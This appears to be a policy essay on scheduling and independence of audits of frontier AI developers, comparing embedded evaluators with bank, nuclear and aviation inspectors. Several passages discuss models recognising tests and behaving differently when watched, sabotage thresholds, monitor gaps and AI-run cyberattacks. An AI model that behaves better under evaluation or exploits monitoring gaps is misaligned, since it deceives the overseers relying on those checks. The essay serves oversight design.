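Examiners' findings remain a useful guide to a bank's condition for roughly six to twelve quarters, and for less time if the bank is in trouble. A yearly examination is therefore frequent enough for most banks. Frontier developers release major models about every 110 days, according to figures cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a developer would release about three models between yearly audits.

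Models also become more capable between audits. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic and Britain's AISI both put the doubling time at about four months in 2026. At that rate, time horizons grow eightfold between yearly audits and 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. An audit is also out of date by the time it is published. If fieldwork lasts three months and the report comes out a month later, time horizons have doubled since the auditors arrived.

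A model with eight times the horizon is not eight times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear solutions, so the horizon is weak evidence of whether a model can help with a biological weapon and no evidence of whether it would deceive its developer. It also doesn't account for the developer's safeguards, which may improve between audits. Even as a measure of ability, it is becoming less exact, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

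But the time horizon can be used to estimate how long one common kind of safety argument will hold. Suppose an auditor accepts that a model is safe to use inside the company because it can only complete tasks that take a skilled person up to four hours, while serious sabotage would take 20. If the horizon doubles every four months, the newest model will reach 20 hours in about nine months. An argument accepted in January would therefore no longer hold for the newest model by October, three months before the next yearly audit. An argument based on something else, such as the model having no access to the company's servers, would not expire as the horizon grew, but an engineer could invalidate it at any time by granting access.

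Attackers' behaviour can change just as fast. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still closely directed the model. In November it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. An auditor who had assessed the company's defences against the first kind of attack in September would have needed to reassess them before the end of the year.

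Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, and findings about surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, to do so more slowly. They expect findings about governance to last longest, because companies rarely change who has authority to stop a release. This ranking is reasonable on average, but a governance finding can become false suddenly. An audit finished in September 2026 that praised OpenAI's cooperation with outside evaluators would have needed revision within weeks, after OpenAI dismissed the employee who was METR's main technical contact.

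### Why a release comes too late

Many safety rules require a check when a developer releases a model. A release is a convenient trigger because it is easy to observe and developers plan for it. But as the attack on Hugging Face showed, a model can do harm while only the developer is using it. A model that a company builds only for its own research might never trigger a review.

Checks can also be triggered before a model is released. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of further training. Checks could also be triggered when staff first use a model or when the developer decides to let agents act with less supervision. These events are harder for outsiders to see than a release, and the developer usually decides whether one has occurred. An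 overseer could check some of them against computing records, since a large training run is difficult to hide from anyone who knows how many chips the company has and how it is using them.

Even a well-timed test may fail if the model recognises it as a test. A surprise visit prevents a firm from clearing away the evidence beforehand, as PIP did, but a model can notice an artificial file name or an unlikely story whenever the test is run. A model that has learned in training to be especially careful in situations that look like tests will give misleading results even if it is not trying to deceive anyone.

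Zou avoided the problem by measuring pollution on days without official monitoring. An evaluator of AI could similarly compare how often a model misbehaves in tests and in records of ordinary use. If agents ignore an instruction in one test out of 1,000 but in one real task out of 100, the tests understate the rate tenfold. Real tasks differ from tests in other ways, so the evaluator would have to compare similar ones. The evaluator would also need access to records that may contain customers' private data. The comparison would still miss harms so rare that they have not yet happened in ordinary use.

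### The schedules developers face

The checks that developers have promised, or that laws and codes require of them, follow several calendars.

| Rule or promise | What is due | When | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Risk report | Every three to six months | Anthropic; METR has reviewed some reports |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR (voluntary) | Assessment of risks, incidents and practices | At any time | METR's embedded team |
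| OpenAI's first embedded assessments (voluntary) | Reports on agreed subjects | Once, after set periods such as six weeks or four months | Outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use, sent to the state | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | Public report on a new or substantially changed model | By the time of release | The developer |
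| California's SB 53 | Incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident report | Within 72 hours | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2028 | Compliance audit | Every year | An outside auditor |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Full risk assessment | Before a model goes on the market | The developer, usually with outside evaluators |
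| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Lighter tests | At points the developer sets, such as a stage of training | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Updated report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer |

California's quarterly summaries and the European code's lighter tests during development partly cover models before release. But in both cases the developer assesses itself and has some say over the timing. The Illinois audit is the only yearly check that a law requires outsiders to carry out, and it is also the slowest on the list.

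None of these rules provides for a surprise check. The developer knows the date, chooses it, or triggers the deadline by deciding that something counts as an incident. Evidence from American air monitoring suggests that behaviour would look best around the dates that matter most, such as the weeks before a release. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to a surprise inspector, because its members already have passes and accounts and can look at a system on any day without an appointment, provided the developer does not restrict their access.

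### Matching the interval to the pace of change

Two proposals would combine several kinds of timing. One, from Brundage and colleagues, would time each check according to how fast its subject changes and let a finding lapse when the conditions it depends on no longer hold.

With such a condition, the auditor of the four-hour model in the earlier example could have limited its conclusion to models with a horizon below, say, ten hours. The conclusion would then have lapsed after about five months without anybody scheduling a new audit. But somebody has to notice that the condition has failed, and if that is the developer, it has a reason to measure late or to argue that the limit does not quite apply. The condition should therefore be something an outsider can observe, or the conclusion should carry an expiry date as well.

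Gomez and colleagues apply similar reasoning to internal auditors, who usually work for the company but report to its board rather than its managers. In other industries, internal auditors commonly review high-risk areas every year, moderate risks every one to two years and low risks every two to three. Gomez and colleagues would keep the yearly cycle for governance and stable systems but audit the fastest-changing areas quarterly or half-yearly, especially after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. For sudden problems outside the audit plan, they suggest rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance.

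They are wary of making every audit frequent because each one takes time from the people being audited. A safety team that spends a week each quarter gathering documents and giving interviews loses a month a year. The Indian experiment supports this caution, since doubling the number of visits achieved little when the visits were untargeted. It also supports their suggestion to revise the audit plan as risks change. Professional guidance recommends that internal auditors review their risk assessment at least quarterly, even if they carry out most audits yearly. An auditor who plans in January to study the public chatbot should be able to switch to internal agents in April.

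Gomez and colleagues also consider continuous auditing, in which software tests a company's controls all the time. The software could, for example, check every hour that everyone able to copy the model weights is approved to do so, and flag any model that staff began to use before the required sign-off. Engineers would have to build and maintain it, but safety staff would no longer need to collect the same logs for every audit. Air monitoring gives a rough idea of the possible savings. EPA figures from 1993 put the annual cost of a monitoring site at about $41,000 with daily readings and $21,000 with readings every sixth day, so six times as many readings cost only about twice as much.

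The software creates a large store of sensitive data that the company must protect, and many internal auditors lack the skills to run the software. It also needs auditing, and if other software does that, that software needs auditing too. The inspector general found that pollution was higher when even daily air monitors were off, so a gap in a continuous record may coincide with the events that most need recording. This suggests that an hour without monitoring at a developer should trigger an investigation.

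Both proposals focus more on how fast the facts change than on whether the people being audited can prepare. Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced visits for their highest assurance level, which nobody can yet provide, and none of the four schedules that Gomez and colleagues compare includes random surprise visits. PIP's quality system hardly changed from year to year, so a schedule based only on the pace of change would have allowed long gaps between announced audits. Surprise checks of simple things, such as who can copy the model weights, need no new science and could begin at the lowest assurance level.

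## Does closeness to the firm weaken the inspector?

An embedded evaluator is well placed to make surprise checks, but works beside the people whose decisions are under review and needs their help. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks to detect risks before they reach the public. Bank supervisors have long worried that these examiners get too close to the bankers.

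### Examiners inside the banks

Resident examiners at a large American bank work on its premises all year. They read internal documents, question managers and check whether the bank has enough capital and sound controls. The law requires the bank to give them the information they ask for, and a poor rating can raise its insurance costs or block a merger.

In 1997 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, helped bring examiners closer to banks by advising the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to replace its single year-end examination with continuous monitoring and to spend more time learning how banks worked. In 2009 the New York Fed's president asked him why it had failed to foresee the financial crisis. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers watered down findings until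 everyone could agree on them. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

Examiners also relied on good relations with bankers to do their work, and often believed that avoiding confrontation helped, according to a passage of Beim's report quoted by Bloomberg. Good relations can bring help that the law can't compel, such as a banker suggesting a better question than the one the examiner asked. But an examiner who depends on such help has a reason to avoid offending the bankers who give it.

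In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In one, just after examiners had questioned Goldman about a deal their team leader considered "legal but shady", an examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to change this finding, pointing to a section of Goldman's code of conduct. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months in the job.

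Segarra sued, alleging retaliation. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her solely because of her performance and rejected her allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts, and that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. A judge dismissed the suit without ruling on whether her account was true. The recordings partly support colleagues who found her abrasive, but two compliance experts consulted by ProPublica agreed with her that the code was not a company-wide policy. Beim told senators that the recordings vividly illustrated his findings, Truthout reported.

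Even if Segarra was right, friendship with Goldman's staff explains only part of what happened. She had been at Goldman for only months, and the pressure on her came from her own superiors. The New York Fed already tried to rotate examiners every few years, but rotation doesn't stop managers from softening examiners' written findings. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if its leaders, worried about losing access to a developer, toned down their embedded staff's findings.

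Bank examiners have much more power than METR's team at Anthropic, and there are more of them. Jacob Krell, the security consultant who called six people too few, also told Global Security Mag that large banks get rotating staff and have processes that have been examined for decades. METR's one advantage is that it can publish. Examiners' findings are normally confidential, partly because bad news about a bank can start a run on it. ProPublica reported in a follow-up that Goldman tightened its rules on employees' trading after the recordings became public. The timing doesn't prove that publicity caused the change, but Goldman had been under private supervision for years.

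### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. Federal rules require the operator to give them office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not tell their colleagues that an inspector has arrived, so even an inspector who is there every day can enter the control room unannounced. Inspectors may also speak to workers privately, whereas OpenAI decides which employees Apollo Research may interview.

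The NRC has several protections against excessive closeness. Inspectors may not own shares in the companies that run the plants, and they have normally had to leave a site after seven years. Regional managers visit to review their work, and visiting specialists carry out the more technical inspections. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, so a state official or campaign group can look for problems that the inspectors mentioned but didn't pursue.

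These protections did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors were at the plant. NRC staff had wanted the operator to shut the plant down and check for cracks by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency made this decision largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown.

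Headquarters made that decision, so moving the resident inspectors more often would not have changed it. The operator had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections of the lid. Even an inspector with full legal powers can miss a problem if nobody examines the affected part.

### Inspectors on the company's payroll

Inspectors are even closer to the firm in aircraft certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and expertise to examine every part. From 2009, Boeing chose these representatives for its own aircraft, and they reported to Boeing managers. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

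In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when software pushed the plane's nose down by mistake, which he considered long enough to be catastrophic. The same software later pushed down the noses of the two aircraft that crashed. A congressional investigation found that several of the representatives knew about the simulator result but did not tell the FAA.

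Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each representative individually and assign its own advisers to them, and a company that interferes with the representatives' work can face a fine. The FAA also has to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of critical design features. But Congress kept delegation because the FAA still could not do all the work itself.

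Embedded AI evaluators are better placed to stay independent than Boeing's representatives, since the developer doesn't employ them or decide their promotions. But the comparison raises a concern about OpenAI's right to approve the individuals Transluce sends. Although someone should check evaluators for conflicts of interest, a developer has little reason to turn away an evaluator who hopes to work for it. Under the aviation law, the government approves the individual representatives.

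### What happens when a different inspector comes

These cases show how closeness to the firm can weaken an inspector, but not how often it does. Three studies compare what different inspectors report about the same businesses.

Since the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered American banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that each gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The schedule decided whose turn it was, so banks could not choose the easier examiner in a difficult year, and federal examiners did not come only when a bank was in trouble.

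Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital after federal examinations. Leniency seems to have contributed to bank failures, which were more common in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones.

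The state supervisors were more lenient mainly where local unemployment was high, and where they had less money and fewer trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The study covers only banks that were in good condition at their previous examination, most of them small, and it measures closeness to a local economy, not to particular bankers. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that state regulators objected to the study. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a state supervisor is the government of the country where the developers are based, since it has the most to lose if they slow down. Moving its inspectors from one developer to another would not change how much it has to lose.

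Restaurant inspections give better evidence about familiarity with a particular business. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied inspections in Florida, where a restaurant often gets a new inspector. After adjusting for differences in inspectors' strictness, they found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on their first visit. If so, even honest inspectors with no personal ties to a restaurant could become less thorough.

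Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *What shapes the gatekeepers?*, examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Audits listed fewer violations when the team had been to the supplier before, and also when the auditors had less experience or training. Familiarity with one factory therefore seems to make auditors less effective, even though experience at many factories seems to help them. The auditors were not assigned at random, so some other difference between the audits might explain part of the result.

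Both studies count violations of known rules. A new restaurant inspector can check a fridge's temperature on the first morning, but a new evaluator at an AI developer may need months to learn which logs exist. Returning evaluators also do not always become lenient. METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports more than once before it judged, in May 2026, that one of them did not adequately support its own conclusion.

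### Leaving for the other side

Inspectors can also get close to a firm by going to work for it. In 2015 an official of the American accounting board, the PCAOB, joined KPMG, one of the audit firms the board inspects. He brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. A colleague who wanted a job at KPMG passed on more information before she joined him there. Over the next two years another PCAOB employee who hoped to move to KPMG supplied later lists. KPMG partners used the lists to have audits reviewed again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff in training exams.

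A one-year cooling-off period would have made the first list almost worthless, because the PCAOB chooses new audits to inspect each year, but it would not have stopped the employee who leaked from inside the PCAOB. An AI evaluator who joined a developer could also bring knowledge of unpublished test questions, or of the harmless fake attacks that overseers plant to test a monitor. An overseer should therefore replace this material whenever someone who knows it leaves.

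The hope of a private job can also make an official stricter, because tough enforcement shows skill. Ed deHaan and three other accounting researchers followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. In the full sample, lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally pursued them more aggressively, though some groups showed signs of the opposite. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This is easier to explain if banks want people who understand the rules than if they mainly reward leniency.

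American patent examiners behaved differently from the SEC lawyers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. One possible explanation is that a company applying for a patent gains directly when the examiner approves it, whereas a law firm hiring an SEC lawyer was usually not the defendant in the lawyer's old cases and wanted a good litigator.

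A frontier developer resembles both kinds of employer. It wants to hire people who can break its models, so an evaluator who wants a job there has a reason to find as many flaws as possible. But the developer also gains if the evaluator decides that those flaws need not delay a release. The prospect of a job may make evaluators search harder for flaws but judge them more leniently, and a count of the flaws they found would reveal only the first effect.

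### The same few people

AI safety is a small field, and its leading figures have often moved between developers, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as the evaluation team. He was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before becoming head of safety at the US government's AI institute in 2024. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Jade Leung, now vice-chair of Britain's institute, both used to work at OpenAI.

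An inspector's donors can also have personal ties to the firms. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic.

None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding. The greater danger is probably cultural capture. Evaluators and developers who trained together may dismiss the same kind of failure as fanciful, and then nobody tests for it. Brief visits by people from banking, aviation or nuclear safety would help, even if the visitors needed someone to explain the models.

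### Rules on shares and jobs

Existing rules treat shares more strictly than future jobs.

| Overseer | While doing the work | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Senior US bank examiners | No shares in banks they examine | Must wait a year before taking pay from a bank they recently examined |
| Lead partners on audits of listed US companies | No shares in the client; must hand over after five years | The audit firm loses the client for a year if someone from the audit team becomes its finance chief |
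| US federal employees, including AI testers | No work on matters that affect their own finances or an employer they are negotiating with | May take the job, but may not represent the company to the government on specific matters they handled |
| British civil servants, including staff of the AI Security Institute | Must declare conflicts | May need approval for some outside jobs for up to two years |
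| Private AI evaluators | Mostly their own policies and contract terms | Mostly their own policies and contract terms |

The last row should change by early 2028, when the rules for auditors in Illinois and California are due. Until then, readers have to trust evaluators to disclose what matters.

A ban on evaluators owning shares in a developer is easy to check, but the prospect of a job there may create a larger conflict of interest, which a register of shareholdings would not show. Suppose one evaluator holds $2 million of the developer's shares, and an honest report would cut their value by 5%. The report would cost that evaluator $100,000. Another evaluator owns no shares but has a 20% chance of a job at the developer, worth an extra $500,000 a year for four years. If the same report ended that chance, the second evaluator's expected loss would be $400,000.

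A cooling-off period makes the hope of a job with the developer less likely to influence evaluators, but it also makes them harder to recruit, because it closes off some better-paid jobs for a time. The ban on senior bank examiners reduces this problem by applying only to banks they recently examined. An AI rule could similarly bar evaluators for a year from joining a developer they had assessed, and require their employer to pay part of their salary during that year if they left to join it. Some of the problem would remain, since an evaluator who hopes to work for another developer may still avoid a reputation for being difficult. Evaluators should also have to report job approaches from developers when they happen, because an offer during an assessment matters more than one a year later.

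### A resident team and a visiting one

Frequent rotation prevents evaluators from becoming too comfortable with the company, but it also removes them just as they begin to understand it. Evidence from accounting suggests that this drawback is real. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent financial reports were more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and they found no evidence that long relationships made fraud more likely.

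The best length of stay for an evaluator depends on how fast they learn and how fast their attention fades. Suppose an evaluator finds 30% of serious problems in the first six months and 70% from then until the end of the second year, after which the rate falls by ten percentage points a year. On average, they would find 50% over a one-year stay, 60% over two or three years, and 54% over five. If the rate fell half as fast, the best stay would be three or four years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. But the example suggests that both yearly rotation and the nuclear regulator's seven years would be poor choices for a developer whose systems take six months to learn.

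Replacing everyone at once would also lose what the team knows. If a team of six replaced two people each year, each person would stay for three years and newcomers would always have experienced colleagues.

A second team could catch what long-serving resident inspectors stop noticing. The residents would learn where the records are and whom to ask. The second team, whose members had never worked with that developer, would visit a few times a year and choose some of the residents' conclusions to retest, using the residents' notes to save time. They would also examine something the residents had not.

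Comparing the two teams' findings would show how well the residents were performing. If the visitors found ten serious problems and the residents had already reported six of them, the residents were probably catching about 60% of the problems that visitors could find. That estimate is likely too high, since both teams will find the obvious problems. If the figure fell from year to year, the residents should be replaced, regardless of their contract terms.

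In the banking study, supervision became more lenient when federal and state supervisors began taking turns instead of both examining a bank in each period. The visitors should therefore work in addition to the residents. State supervisors also reversed some of the federal downgrades, so the residents should not be able to overrule the visitors. Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that banks tidied their accounts as a federal examination approached, so the developer should not know when the visitors are coming.

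Three visitors who spent a month at each of six developers twice a year would be busy full-time, but would add only about 8% to the working time of six-person resident teams. Ensuring that no developer chose the visitors and that all six admitted them would require either a law or an agreement that no developer could leave after a bad report.
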